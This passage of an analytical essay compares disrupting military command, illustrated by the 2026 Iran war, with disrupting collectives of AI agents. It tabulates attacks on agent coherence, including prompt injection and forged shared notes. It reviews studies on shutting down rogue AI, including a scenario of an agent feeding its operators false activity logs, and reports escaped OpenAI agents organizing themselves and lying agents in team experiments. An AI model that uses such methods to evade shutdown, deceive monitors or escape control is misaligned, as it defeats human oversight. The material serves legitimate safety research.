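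The strikes on other Gulf states look more deliberate. On the same weekend Ada Derana's *Iran FM* (2026) listed incidents in Dubai, Doha and Manama, which are hard to blame on one stray unit. Dawn (2026) reports that in mid-March Araghchi defended strikes near Gulf cities by saying that American troops had moved from their bases into hotels. He acknowledged that the strikes had harmed people in neighbouring countries but blamed the United States for starting the war. Advance instructions to hit American forces in the Gulf would explain both the spread of the strikes and Araghchi's defence of them.

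Whoever ordered them, the strikes made the war harder to end. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bombed Iran after it hit their energy sites, according to officials cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so more governments had to agree to stop. Araghchi also had to call the foreign ministers of Oman and Qatar, both possible go-betweens, about attacks on their countries. By 7 March, the war had killed six American soldiers, 11 people in Israel, over 290 in Lebanon and at least 1,230 in Iran, according to official counts in Fortune (2026).

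### How the firing stopped

The ceasefire of early April is better evidence of control over Iran's units than anything Iranian officials said about them. Iran's missile crews kept firing for almost six weeks after Khamenei's death, then stopped. AP called the missiles fired at Israel on 7 June the first such bombardment since the ceasefire, so the crews had apparently held their fire against Israel for about two months. Somebody in Tehran could therefore agree to a halt, and the crews received the order and obeyed it.

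The order to halt may have been easier to deliver than an order to attack, because an attack order has to stay secret, while a government can announce a ceasefire on television and radio, where any crew can hear it. A jammer who wants peace can let that broadcast through. Crews might still take it for a forgery, as Onoda did, and Iranian crews would have had some reason to.

The 2026 war lasted more than three times as long as the war of June 2025, which Khamenei survived. That difference fits the argument, but the attackers also have a say in when a war ends. They began the 2026 war by killing Iran's head of state, which may have made both sides less willing to settle.

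Fighting resumed in the summer, mainly over shipping. After an Iranian drone hit a tanker on 27 June, the United States bombed Iranian drone stores and radars, and Iran attacked American facilities overnight, according to *Iran Claims Sole Control Of Hormuz Strait As Truce Frays*. The two governments then agreed to stop again. In July Iran hit a container ship off Oman, leaving one crew member missing, and the Revolutionary Guard said that ships had ignored its warnings, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Iran's foreign ministry was trying to negotiate a say over the same traffic with Oman until those talks failed in mid-July, according to Iran International, so the Guard and the diplomats apparently wanted the same thing and used different means. The attacks do not look like the acts of units that hadn't heard about a ceasefire.

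The Guard answers to the supreme leader, not the foreign minister, so Araghchi could not have promised its restraint on his own authority. An attacker can easily mistake the official who talks to foreigners for one who can halt missile launches.

### Why the problem may be smaller than it looks

An attack on command is rarely complete. Jamming that cuts a battery off from its headquarters can leave national leaders able to reach a neutral embassy. An attacker can also block the enemy's channels for a few hours to disrupt an offensive and then restore them. The objection that nobody will be left to order a halt is therefore much weaker against attacks on communication links than against killing leaders, which cannot be undone.

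Successors sometimes want peace more than the leaders they replace. Hitler's successor surrendered within about a week, Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire on terms that Nasrallah had rejected, and Venezuela's new president made concessions that suited Washington. But Nasrallah had replaced a leader whom Israel killed, and he made Hezbollah stronger. Khamenei's son filled Iran's top military posts with hardliners. Jones and Olken's comparison of assassinations gives only weak evidence that killing a leader shortens a war.

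A successor also needs time to take control. Iran had weeks to find one while firing at most a few dozen missiles a day. Schelling observed that if each side could destroy only one city a week, or even one an hour, nobody could responsibly ignore the chance to stop the war. If the exchange takes half an hour, it may be over before the successor knows he is in charge.

Dispersed forces can also run out of weapons. A force that has 1,000 missiles, fires 15 a day and gets no resupply will run out in 67 days. Waiting that long is tolerable if most of the missiles miss or defences shoot them down, but not if the remaining weapons are nuclear. Even a single drone can drive tankers away from a strait. Modern Diplomacy argues that an attacker should concentrate on such an enemy's supplies, money and communications, but destroying the communications would again make it hard to deliver an order to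 stop.

Finally, the instructions that let units fight alone can include a time limit. A general might authorize a missile battery to fire for three days after losing contact and then stand down unless it receives new orders. An enemy who learned of the limit could try to wait it out, so armies have a reason not to set one. Without a limit, a unit may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition, much as AI agents may keep working after they lose their coordinator.

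### What an attacker should preserve

An attacker who wants a settlement should leave alive at least one person whom the enemy's forces would obey, and should identify that person before the first strike. In a system with named successors, that person need not be the top leader. Schelling added that the attacker can influence who takes over, because negotiating with one claimant and ignoring another helps decide whom the forces accept.

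That person needs a way to talk to the attacker and a way to reach his own units. A neutral go-between can carry messages to the attacker. Public broadcasters may be enough to reach the units, provided that the units can tell a real announcement from a fake one. An attacker who forges orders during the war therefore makes it harder for his enemy to end it. Schelling thought that if the enemy had nuclear weapons, both sides would have to prepare these arrangements before the war.

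The attacker should also hold back some of the damage he could do. Schelling held that coercion depends more on the harm still to come than on the harm already done, and a government that has lost everything has no reason to order a halt. Soldiers also need a reason to obey that order, and they are more likely to lay down their weapons if they expect to be taken prisoner rather than killed.

The drawback of sparing an enemy's command is that a government able to stop its forces can also direct them. Schelling thought that if an enemy was certain to fire everything as fast as possible, the case for destroying his weapons at once was conclusive, and sparing his command would then gain nothing.

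## What holds a collective of AI agents together, and where it could be broken

An attacker who wants to destroy or spare an enemy's command has to know what it consists of. A collective of AI agents may have coordinators and message channels, much as an army has commanders and radios, but much of its coherence comes from things an army lacks, such as a single set of model weights shared by every member.

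### Seven sources of coherence

| Source | What it gives the collective | How to attack it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | The same knowledge and habits | Find an input that misleads the model | Most copies make the same mistake |
| Shared instructions | A common aim and common rules | Change them or plant new ones | Agents work promptly toward the wrong aim |
| Coordinators | A division of work and a choice between plans | Stop the coordinating agents | Delay until another agent takes over |
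| Message channels | News of what others have found | Block or flood them | Duplicated work and gaps |
| Shared memory | A record that outlasts each agent | Delete or falsify it | New agents start from nothing or from errors |
| Proof of identity | A way to tell members from impostors | Steal or cancel keys and accounts | Impostors give orders, or members lose access |
| The computers that run the model | The ability to act at all | Switch off, seize or disconnect them | Agents on those computers stop |

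Copies of a model do not share an aim just because they share weights. Two copies can play opposite sides of a chess game, each trying to win, because their instructions differ. An attacker can therefore turn agents in a collective against one another without changing the weights if he can change what they read. Agents receive their instructions as text, and the web pages and files they work on are also text, so he can hide an order in a document that an agent will open. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

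Proof of identity matters more to copies of the same AI model than to soldiers. A radio operator may notice an impostor's odd voice or turn of phrase, but an impostor running on the same weights writes just as a real member would. The copies need cryptographic keys or accounts to tell members from outsiders. Whoever issues the accounts can also cancel them and lock out real members.

### Sixteen agents without a coordinator

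A collective doesn't need a coordinator if its agents can coordinate through shared memory. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes setting 16 copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The agents had no coordinator and could not send one another messages. To claim a task, an agent put a text file with the task's name into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that stored their work rejected one claim, and that agent had to choose another task.

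Each new session began with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep progress files up to date for later sessions. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The resulting program could compile Linux, a widely used operating system.

An attacker would have gained little by stopping one of these agents, because the next session could pick up its task. But the agents all depended on the shared folder. Deleting its claim files would have led agents to duplicate work, and adding a false claim for every open task might have left all 16 with no task to claim.

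### One hundred copies and one hundred tasks

Suppose 100 copies of an AI agent face 100 tasks, each copy has time for only one, and they cannot communicate. If each picks at random, a particular task goes undone only when all 100 copies pick something else, which has a probability of (99/100)^100, or about 0.37. On average, the copies therefore complete about 63 tasks, and about 37 copies duplicate another copy's work. If all 100 reason identically from the same information, they choose the same task and only one gets done. If somebody numbered the copies and the tasks beforehand, each copy can take the task with its own number, and they complete all 100.

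Copies of a model need a rule that links each copy to its share of the work, as well as a way to tell themselves apart. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model collect eight balls without communicating, and the copies lost a turn whenever both reached for the same ball. With the model's randomness turned off, they never finished in time, even when the researchers named one Leader and the other Follower, because those names don't determine which balls each copy should collect. The copies did far better when the researchers had each one divide up the whole job and then take the part its label implied.

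Randomness helps identical copies to separate, but it cannot guarantee that they do. Yuan and colleagues proved that copies choosing from the same odds do best when every task is equally likely. For 100 copies and 100 tasks, the chance that all of them choose differently is then

(1 − 1/100)(1 − 2/100) … (1 − 99/100) ≈ 10^−42

Copies of an agent may repeat the same mistake together even when they can see it. In *LoopBench* (2025), each agent in a ring tries to pick a different colour from its neighbours. If all of them start on red and follow the same fixed rule, they switch to blue at the same time, and then back to red.

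Agents can solve the numbering problem with a single short exchange. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which each agent draws a random string and announces it, and the order of the strings becomes the order of the agents. With 32-bit strings, the chance that at least two of 100 copies draw the same string is about one in a million. A jammer who wants to stop the copies from dividing the work therefore has to start before the exchange, because afterward every copy has its number.

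Now suppose the attacker destroys 20 of the numbered copies before they finish. The other 80 complete their tasks, but nobody knows which 20 are missing. Copies that choose at random lose fewer tasks to the same attack, because they were already duplicating so much work. The 80 left complete about 55 tasks instead of 63, which is still fewer than the numbered copies complete.

The numbered copies could protect themselves by each doing the next copy's task as well as their own. A task would then go undone only if the attacker had destroyed both copies responsible for it, so about four tasks would be left undone instead of 20. But the 80 survivors would do 80 extra tasks to complete about 16 more. If they could read a shared list of finished work, they would need only 20 extra tasks to complete everything. Removing members and blocking the list together therefore does more harm than either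 attack alone.

The damage is also worse when tasks depend on one another. Suppose the 100 tasks make up ten projects of ten tasks each, and a project is useless until all its tasks are done. If 20 copies are lost at random, each project has only about a 10 per cent chance of being complete, so the collective does 80 per cent of the work but finishes, on average, about one project out of ten.

### Why copies might be hard to disrupt

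Copies of an AI model already have the common training that command by intent requires. If they also have the same statement of purpose, a copy that loses contact can estimate fairly well what the others would do. That helps when they should all do the same thing but does harm when they need to divide the work.

Training may also have given copies a habit of cooperating. The Columbia University computer scientist Vishal Misra said that OpenAI's escaped agents communicated because their training had rewarded it, according to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. Such a habit would survive the loss of any particular leader.

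Any copy of the same model has the skills to replace a coordinator. The leaders of the terrorist groups that Price studied could not pass on their charisma, and some kept their plans to themselves. An AI coordinator's knowledge is either in its weights, which every copy has, or in the text it has read and written while working, which a computer can copy exactly. Its successor can therefore receive the complete record, whereas a human deputy would get a briefing. Starting a replacement takes minutes if a suitable computer is free.

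The successor can use only what the coordinator saved. If the coordinator writes its decisions to a shared file every ten minutes, the collective loses at most the last ten minutes of decisions in a sudden attack, but it loses any plan the coordinator never saved. The successor also needs time to read the record. Carlini found that new sessions spent significant time finding their way around a large project. A model can take in only so much text at once, so if the record is long, the successor may have to rely on a summary that leaves out details it needs.

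Identical copies may also have trouble replacing their coordinator. If 99 copies notice that it has stopped answering, each may wait for another to take over, or all 99 may appoint themselves. In the second case, their plans would probably be similar in style but based on different information, so members could receive conflicting orders. A list of successors made in advance solves this, as Iran's named deputies were meant to do for its senior posts.

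### How copies fail together

Copies of an agent are easy to replace because they are alike, but they also share weaknesses, so one cause can make many of them fail at once. This is called common-mode failure, and it already happens in ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks.

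Suppose a forged message deceives its reader one time in ten. If 100 people each judge it independently, it deceives about ten of them, and the other 90 can correct the mistake. If 100 copies of one model all respond alike, it deceives either nobody or, one time in ten, everybody. The average number deceived is the same, but an attacker can keep trying. With 20 different forgeries, his chance of deceiving the whole collective at least once is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. If he can run the same model himself, he can test forgeries in private and send only one that works.

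Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes, because they have read different files and received different messages, and models usually choose their words with some randomness. But Carlini's agents came close to failing together. Early in the project, each agent could pick a different fault to repair from among hundreds. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

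Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and leaving the rest to the agents' compiler. This was enough for the agents, all copies of one model, to run into different bugs.

A collective could also mix models from several companies, so that an attacker would need a forgery that worked on all of them. This may protect less than expected, because different models can behave alike. Yuan and colleagues cite three studies in which different language models gave strikingly similar outputs, and their method for separating agents has to work despite that similarity. Mixing models also loses some of the shared understanding that makes copies of one model easy to coordinate.

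Agents can also pass mistakes and aims to one another through their shared notes. When stuck on a bug, Carlini's agents often kept a list of approaches that had failed. If one agent wrongly listed a sound approach, every later session that read the list might avoid it, including sessions that would have found the right answer alone. An aim can spread in the same way. If a shared file describes the team's real job as making the tests pass by any means, a new agent may have no way to tell whether the team's human owner, an attacker or a confused colleague wrote that.

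### When one company runs the model

Many agents use a hosted model, meaning that a company keeps the weights on its own servers. The agents' tools and notes may be on thousands of other computers, but each time an agent needs to choose its next step, it sends its text to the company and waits for an answer. If the company stops answering, every agent using its model stops at that step, however many there are. Russian soldiers who lost Starlink could still act on their own judgement, but a hosted agent can't choose its next step without its model.

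Stopping the model does not undo what the agents have already done, and an ordinary program that an agent has started on another computer keeps running. The company that runs the model also has to know which of its customers' requests come from the collective. If it can't tell, it has to choose between letting the agents continue and cutting off everyone who uses the model.

Governments may find it hard to stop a model if the company will not. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible measures by severity. The first steps are to detect the problem and cancel the agent's accounts. If that fails, the developer can shut down the model or the data centre's operator can shut down the building. The last resorts are to disconnect the building from the network or cut its electricity. The paper found that neither federal nor state officials in the United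 States could lawfully cut the power quickly. It also found that on-site generators and batteries had kept data centres running in two recent cases when the grid connection was lost.

A developer may not be able to switch off its own model. In one scenario that Colgan and colleagues describe, a company licenses its weights to a smaller firm, which adapts them for commercial hacking and runs the resulting agent in a rented data centre, where the developer has no control over it. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, creates accounts that nobody has listed, and sends the firm false activity logs. The whole agent still runs in one place that the authorities could find and switch off, but a content attack on the firm's monitoring prevents anyone from realizing that this is necessary.

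The authors consider a power cut useful mainly when the hardware is identifiable and the agent cannot quickly set itself up elsewhere. If an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, they will cut power to the wrong machine. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) likewise warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

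### When copies run on many machines

A collective can escape this weakness by copying the weights to computers that its developer does not control. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, told reporters that an agent might rent computing power or run unnoticed on someone else's account, in which case "there's no one to turn you off", Gulf News reports. However, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne blamed the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents on negligence and saw no sign of a super-capable AI going rogue.

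Size limits how quickly a large model could spread. A model with a trillion one-byte weights is a terabyte file, which takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit data-centre connection and about 22 hours over a 100-megabit home line. The model also needs specialized chips to run at a useful speed, so the cheap television boxes that made up most of the Kimwolf botnet would not be suitable hosts. Still, as Colgan and colleagues point out, running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so many more sites could host one than could have produced it.

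Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at RAND, examined how the United States might attack a collective that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, he looked for measures that could work globally, at short notice and without other countries' agreement. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI.

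The most violent option is to attack the computers with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear warheads exploded in space. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy many small electronic parts. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large computing centres may give similar protection. A warhead produces a near-maximum pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 warheads. Each could be detonated only after the atmosphere had recovered from the one before.

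Other nuclear powers could mistake such an attack for the start of a nuclear war. It would also wreck the electricity grids people would need to keep fighting the AI, and the AI might have shielded machines or backups. Vermeer thought this option was probably not viable and preferred cutting power to particular data centres wherever authorities could identify them.

Shutting down the internet would be a link attack, and Vermeer considered three ways to do it. In one, the large networks that carry long-distance traffic would stop announcing routes, but they would have to act together, and many are outside the United States. In another, the operators of the root servers, the top level of the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, would switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators are American. But stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a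 day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

Crews could also disconnect the undersea cables and the buildings where networks exchange traffic. There are more than 1,000 such buildings, but Vermeer estimated that disabling the busiest 10 to 20, together with key groups of cables, would disrupt most traffic. Private lines and satellites would remain.

A partial shutdown would also hinder copying much more than coordination. If the surviving links carried one megabit per second, copying the terabyte of weights would take about three months, while a message of 10,000 characters would still arrive in less than a tenth of a second. The collective might stop growing, but its existing copies could keep dividing work and sharing discoveries. Copies that lost contact could carry on with their last tasks, as Iranian missile units may have done in 2026. People would have to find and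 remove the copies without using the internet.

Vermeer's remaining option is to build specialized AI to fight the collective on the machines it has occupied. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto those machines and use up their computing power, while hunter/killer programs would find and delete the rogue copies. The hunters might have whole data centres to run on, whereas the collective would have to steal its computing power. But Vermeer worried that a hunter under tight human control might be too restricted to win, and one without it might become a second rogue AI. He found this option more promising than the other two, though highly speculative.

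Vermeer's analysis is a careful argument without experiments, and some of its conclusions depend on his assumption that the AI can find new routes when the usual ones fail. A less capable collective might halt when website names stop working, and local measures might be enough against one that had reached only a few dozen sites. He concluded that governments should prevent such a situation and agree on a joint response beforehand.

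### Officials rehearse the attack

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which officials, former officials and analysts played the U.S. president's top security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack of unknown origin took over vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

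The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for war around Taiwan, but against a rogue AI they wanted China's help to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. They could not easily do both, so uncertainty about the attacker was enough to delay and divide the human side, even though all the advisers were alive and in the same room.

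In the second half, players in every run wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a way to shut down selected systems without shutting down everything, and they wanted to understand the AI's motives better so they could communicate with it. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks the government would need to organize its response.

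Smith and colleagues report that the players' three priorities were a detailed response plan written before any crisis, faster ways to analyse an unfamiliar AI, and more resilient critical infrastructure. About 50 people took part in the four runs, and the scenario fixed the agents' behaviour in advance. The exercise therefore gives some evidence about how officials would react, but none about which attacks would break the agents' coherence.

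### Three predictions

Teams of agents in laboratories and the OpenAI agents that organized themselves in July 2026 offer ways to test the arguments on both sides. Three predictions follow from them:

1. Stopping a coordinator will delay a collective of copies only briefly if its notes and an agreed order of succession survive. The delay should be close to the time a replacement needs to start and read the notes. If members are still giving one another conflicting orders long afterwards, copies are not as interchangeable as their identical weights suggest.

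2. Blocking a collective's channels will do little harm when its members have separate tasks that somebody assigned beforehand. It will do much more harm when tasks depend on one another or the situation changes after the block begins. If the harm is the same in both cases, the messages were probably doing something besides dividing the work, such as catching mistakes.

3. A false message or a corrupted note will do more damage than removing a few agents, and copies will tend to fail together. Across many trials, a forgery should deceive either almost all copies of one model or almost none, while a team of different models should more often be partly deceived. If mixed teams also fail all at once, their models share the weakness. If the copies divide over the forgery as independent people would, then their separate experiences protect them more than the arithmetic of common-mode failure implies.

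## Experiments on teams of AI agents under disruption

In recent laboratory studies, researchers have removed agents or dropped messages in teams of three to 50 AI agents and compared the results with runs of the same task without the fault. The studies mostly measure task performance, which is cruder than measuring coherence, but their results bear on all three predictions.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares teams of AI agents with networks of computers, whose failures engineers have studied for decades. The comparison fits much of what can go wrong, but engineers usually assume that a computer fails in a few well-defined ways, such as no longer responding. An AI agent can also keep responding while it misreads a message or passes on a plausible mistake.

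### Teams that cannot talk

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of agents running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The players picked apples from six trees in a simulated orchard. Apples regrew on a tree until somebody took its last one, which killed the tree. Every group shared the orchard with a bot that picked apples without restraint. The researchers also removed apples one to three times per game, and each apple had a 30, 50 or 70 per cent chance of disappearing each time. Only some groups could exchange messages.

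People kept the orchard going with or without messages. AI groups that could not communicate did much worse as the losses grew. Those that could communicate coped with several of the intermediate scenarios, but they did worse than people and failed when removals were both frequent and heavy. The AI groups regularly stripped the orchard bare within 250 steps, so the researchers ran a longer, 1,000-step test with people only.

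The people seem to have avoided taking the last apple from a tree, a habit that needs no discussion if everyone follows it. The AI groups may have needed messages because they lacked this habit. But the experiment disrupted the supply of apples, not communication. The groups without messages had never been able to send them, so the results do not show what happens when a group that relies on messages suddenly loses them.

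Teams of newer models sometimes do better without communicating. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three and six agents in a game where they gather resources and make tools, and where the most valuable resources require several agents to act together. Some teams could not communicate, some had a leader that coordinated the others, and some formed a chain in which agents spoke in turn before acting. The table gives average scores over five runs.

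| Model | Agents | No communication | Leader | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 809 | 267 | 182 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 691 | 230 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 | 147 | 39 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6 | 87 | 142 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3 | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 | 33 | 51 | 20 |

The clock kept running while agents talked, so the three GPT-5.4 agents with a leader completed 68 steps, compared with 100 for the silent team. They also scored half as much per step, so lost time explains only part of the gap. A leader did help the two weaker models in teams of six. Scores varied widely between runs (the score of 809 has a standard deviation of 406), so small differences in the table mean little.

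Jamming a team of strong agents might not harm its performance on a task like this. That fits the prediction that blocking channels matters little when members have separate work, although nobody had assigned the work beforehand. It does not settle the harder case, in which agents divide up the information and then lose contact halfway through.

The timing of jamming may also matter for teams of AI agents. In the artificial tasks of *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), a single compact message could work as well as a back-and-forth exchange. Jamming that starts after that message has arrived would achieve little. Agents that had received complete information also sometimes failed to use it, so lost messages do not explain every failure of coordination.

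### Messages that go missing

The largest study of message faults in transit is *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, with three model configurations. They interfered with messages at chosen points, so that some were lost and others arrived late, incomplete or corrupted. The teams were arranged in a sequence, in a hierarchy, or with a flat structure.

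Under these faults the flat teams completed 53.0 per cent of tasks, the sequential teams 3.3 per cent and the hierarchical teams 3.2 per cent. Almost all of the difference came from faults at the last step, when one agent hands its results to another that checks them or makes the decision. When that message was lost, the flat teams' success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others', mainly because the deciding agent could get the evidence by another path. When the fault occurred earlier, in an instruction or a tool's result, the three arrangements did almost equally well.

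Switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19 to 27 per cent of the runs that had failed, while switching to another model rescued less than 5 per cent. Within the range of models tested, an attacker would therefore learn more from knowing how the agents are connected than from knowing which model they run on. The spare path helped only while the fault did not reach it, and when the same fault reached every path, the team could not recover the evidence.

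About a fifth of the failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, but the share was 76 per cent when messages arrived incomplete. An agent may mistake part of a report for the whole, whereas it can ask again if it receives nothing.

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) tested teams against an active opponent. Four simulated defenders guarded an area for 40 seconds against two or four intruders, and every agent on both sides ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost Google model. In one kind of team, a commander assigned all the tasks. In another, the defenders bid for tasks in an auction and settled conflicts by exchanging messages. In a third, each defender took the task it rated highest without consulting anyone.

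Leaving aside the games with false reports, intruders got through in 15 per cent of games against the auction team, 29 per cent against the independent defenders and 32 per cent against the commander's team. The commander's team also suffered most when communications got worse:

| Disruption | Rise in the commander's breach rate | Change for the auction team |
|---|---|---|
| Messages lost independently | At most 2 points | At most 2 points |
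| Same average loss, but in bursts | 10 points | At most 5 points |
| Short radio range, so messages need relaying | 18 points | At most 5 points |
| One defender reports false positions | 12 points | At most 5 points |

The first two rows have the same average loss, but a burst destroys several messages in succession, so a repeated order is likely to be lost along with the original. With only 30 starting positions, these figures are imprecise, and the uncertainty range for the 18 points runs from 1 to 36.

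The auction team succeeded partly because an ordinary program compared the bids. When the researchers gave the low-cost model more control over its bids, the team's breach rate rose by 38 points. They also stopped the simulated clock while the models were thinking, which in reality took about two seconds each time. This removed much of the delay from deliberation that slowed the talking teams in *COOP²*.

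### Members that disappear

In *Proxifield*, Tambwekar, Feng and colleagues (2026) at the company Distyl AI made agents drop out permanently. Their 25 agents ran on a large Qwen3.5 model and searched a simulated sea for people drifting after a crash. In the harshest test, each agent had an 80 per cent chance of dropping out by the end. The researchers compared three other methods with their own, in which a program sends each agent's proposal to the other agents whose knowledge or plans are most relevant to it.

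| Arrangement | Share of its normal reward the team kept | People rescued, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxifield | 74% | 60 |
| Shared record that every agent reads | 58% | 10 |
| No communication | 40% | 12 |
| One coordinator | 39% | 10 |

Agents left gradually, so on average about half were still working. A team whose output was proportional to its working members would have kept roughly half of its reward. The coordinator's team did worse, and Proxifield did better because its remaining agents spread out. Proxifield's agents covered 52 different squares per 100 searches, while the other teams covered between 8 and 14.

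The first column of figures makes weak teams look better than they are. The team with the shared record kept 58 per cent of its reward but rescued no more people than the coordinator's team, because it had done poorly even before any agents dropped out. Proxifield also led the coordinator's team when no agents were missing, and its lead grew from 5 per cent with five agents to 60 per cent with 50, apparently because one coordinator could not keep up with so many workers.

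The experiment removed agents but not the program that routes their messages. That program compares all the agents with one another in every round, so it might give an attacker a central point to target even in a team with no leader. The results come from one game, with five runs per setting.

The coordinator could drop out like any other agent, and the paper describes no successor, so the first prediction, which assumed an agreed order of succession and saved notes, remains untested. *MA-Mesh* (2026) proposes a design in which a model writes rules before work starts for when an agent counts as failed, and a "meta-agent" then replaces failed agents with new ones in the same roles. This should help against scattered losses, but an attacker would have reason to target the meta-agent first.

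### Agents that give random answers

An agent can also stay in the team and talk nonsense. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, had 10 to 20 agents discuss questions for three rounds and then vote. In each round, every agent had a probability *p* of giving a random answer. The researchers measured accuracy *F*(*p*) at six levels of *p* and defined resilience as

*R* = [*F*(0) + 2*F*(0.2) + 2*F*(0.4) + 2*F*(0.6) + 2*F*(0.8) + *F*(1)] / 10*F*(0)

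which is 1 for a team that errors do not affect. Suppose that a team answers 60 per cent of questions correctly without errors, and 58, 54, 45, 30 and 10 per cent as *p* rises. Its resilience is 444/600 = 0.74.

Resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links, but slowly. On hard mathematics problems, the best designs scored 0.81 with 10 agents and 10 links, and 0.85 with 20 agents and 60 links. Baran likewise found that spare links soon stop adding much resilience. With the same number of agents and links, a hierarchy scored higher than a design centred on one agent.

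The agents' instructions seem to have mattered more than the links between them. A method that designed the network but left the instructions unchanged scored 0.49 with ten agents and ten links. Methods that connected the agents at random but improved their instructions reached 0.76 to 0.79. One set of instructions improved by *ResMAS* tells each agent to watch for misleading information from the other agents.

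Random errors are an easy test for a team that votes, because the wrong votes are usually spread over several answers. For example, if four of ten agents know which of ten possible answers is right and the other six guess at random, the right answer wins about 99 times in 100. But if those six all choose the same wrong answer, that answer wins 6 to 4.

### Agents that lie

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested deliberately misleading agents in teams of seven. An earlier method weights each answer by the confidence its sender reports, so a liar can gain influence by claiming to be certain. In one test, four honest agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, probably the strongest model in any of these experiments, and three other agents gave wrong answers with full confidence. The honest agents had solved every problem in a set of competition mathematics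 before the discussion, but after six rounds they had only 10 per cent right.

They also failed together. If each had kept an independent 10 per cent chance of being right, a majority would have been right on fewer than one problem in 200, but the majority was right on one in ten. This fits the third prediction, that copies would show common-mode failure. But the rule that favours the most confident answer would probably cause it in any team. In a mixed team of four GPT-5 agents, two GPT-4o agents and one liar, accuracy on common-sense questions fell to 17 per cent for both models, from 85 per cent for GPT-5 and 72 per cent for GPT-4o. Mixing models therefore does not protect a team if they all follow the same bad rule about whom to believe.

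In Lee and colleagues' method, each agent judges the answers it receives and discards up to three that it rates below its own. With this method, the GPT-5.6 Sol agents still got 93 per cent right despite the three liars. The Byzantine generals would have needed ten members to cope with three traitors, but they had to agree on an order they could not check. An agent can check a solution to a mathematics problem but may be unable to check a report that a server is down or that the plan has changed. The method also depends on the agents' judgement, since an overconfident agent may discard the right answers.

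When an answer is hard to judge, a team can consider the record of the agent that gave it. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) gave each agent a score that rose or fell with its contribution to earlier answers, and a coordinator gave more weight to agents with higher scores. Each team had five agents running on small open models, and three of the five were trying to mislead the others. On school mathematics, the scores raised one team's accuracy from 23 to 43 per cent. Across all models and tasks, the effect ranged from a loss of 7 percentage points to a gain of 51, and was usually a gain of 5 to 20.

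A team can outvote a dishonest majority in this way only if a grader it trusts can judge each answer afterwards. In this experiment the grader was a separate model. An attacker who corrupted it would control which agents the team believed. An attacker could also have his agents behave well until their scores were high, then start giving bad answers.

In the game of defenders and intruders, short radio range raised the commander's breach rate by 18 points, while one lying defender raised it by 12. Since one false reporter among four is a large share, this is some evidence against the prediction that corrupted messages do more harm than other disruptions, although the researchers never removed a defender for comparison. Using a stronger model as commander cut the breach rate under false reports by 30 points.

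The same defenders were easier to fool with a disguise. In a version of the game with pictures, some intruders looked like birds. Defenders running on a stronger model stopped pursuing them in 59 to 61 per cent of decisions, compared with 1 to 16 per cent for undisguised intruders. The low-cost model also took them for birds, so a team using both models would have had the same weakness. A one-sentence warning in the instructions cut the error rate to between 0 and 25 per cent, but such a warning only helps against a trick that somebody has foreseen.

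### Whether a hierarchy helps

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, an often-cited 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues, found that a hierarchy, in which one agent directs two others who also talk to each other, lost less performance than a chain or a flat team when one agent made mistakes. Newer results appear to reverse this, since hierarchical teams almost always failed in the study of lost messages and the commander's team did badly against intruders.

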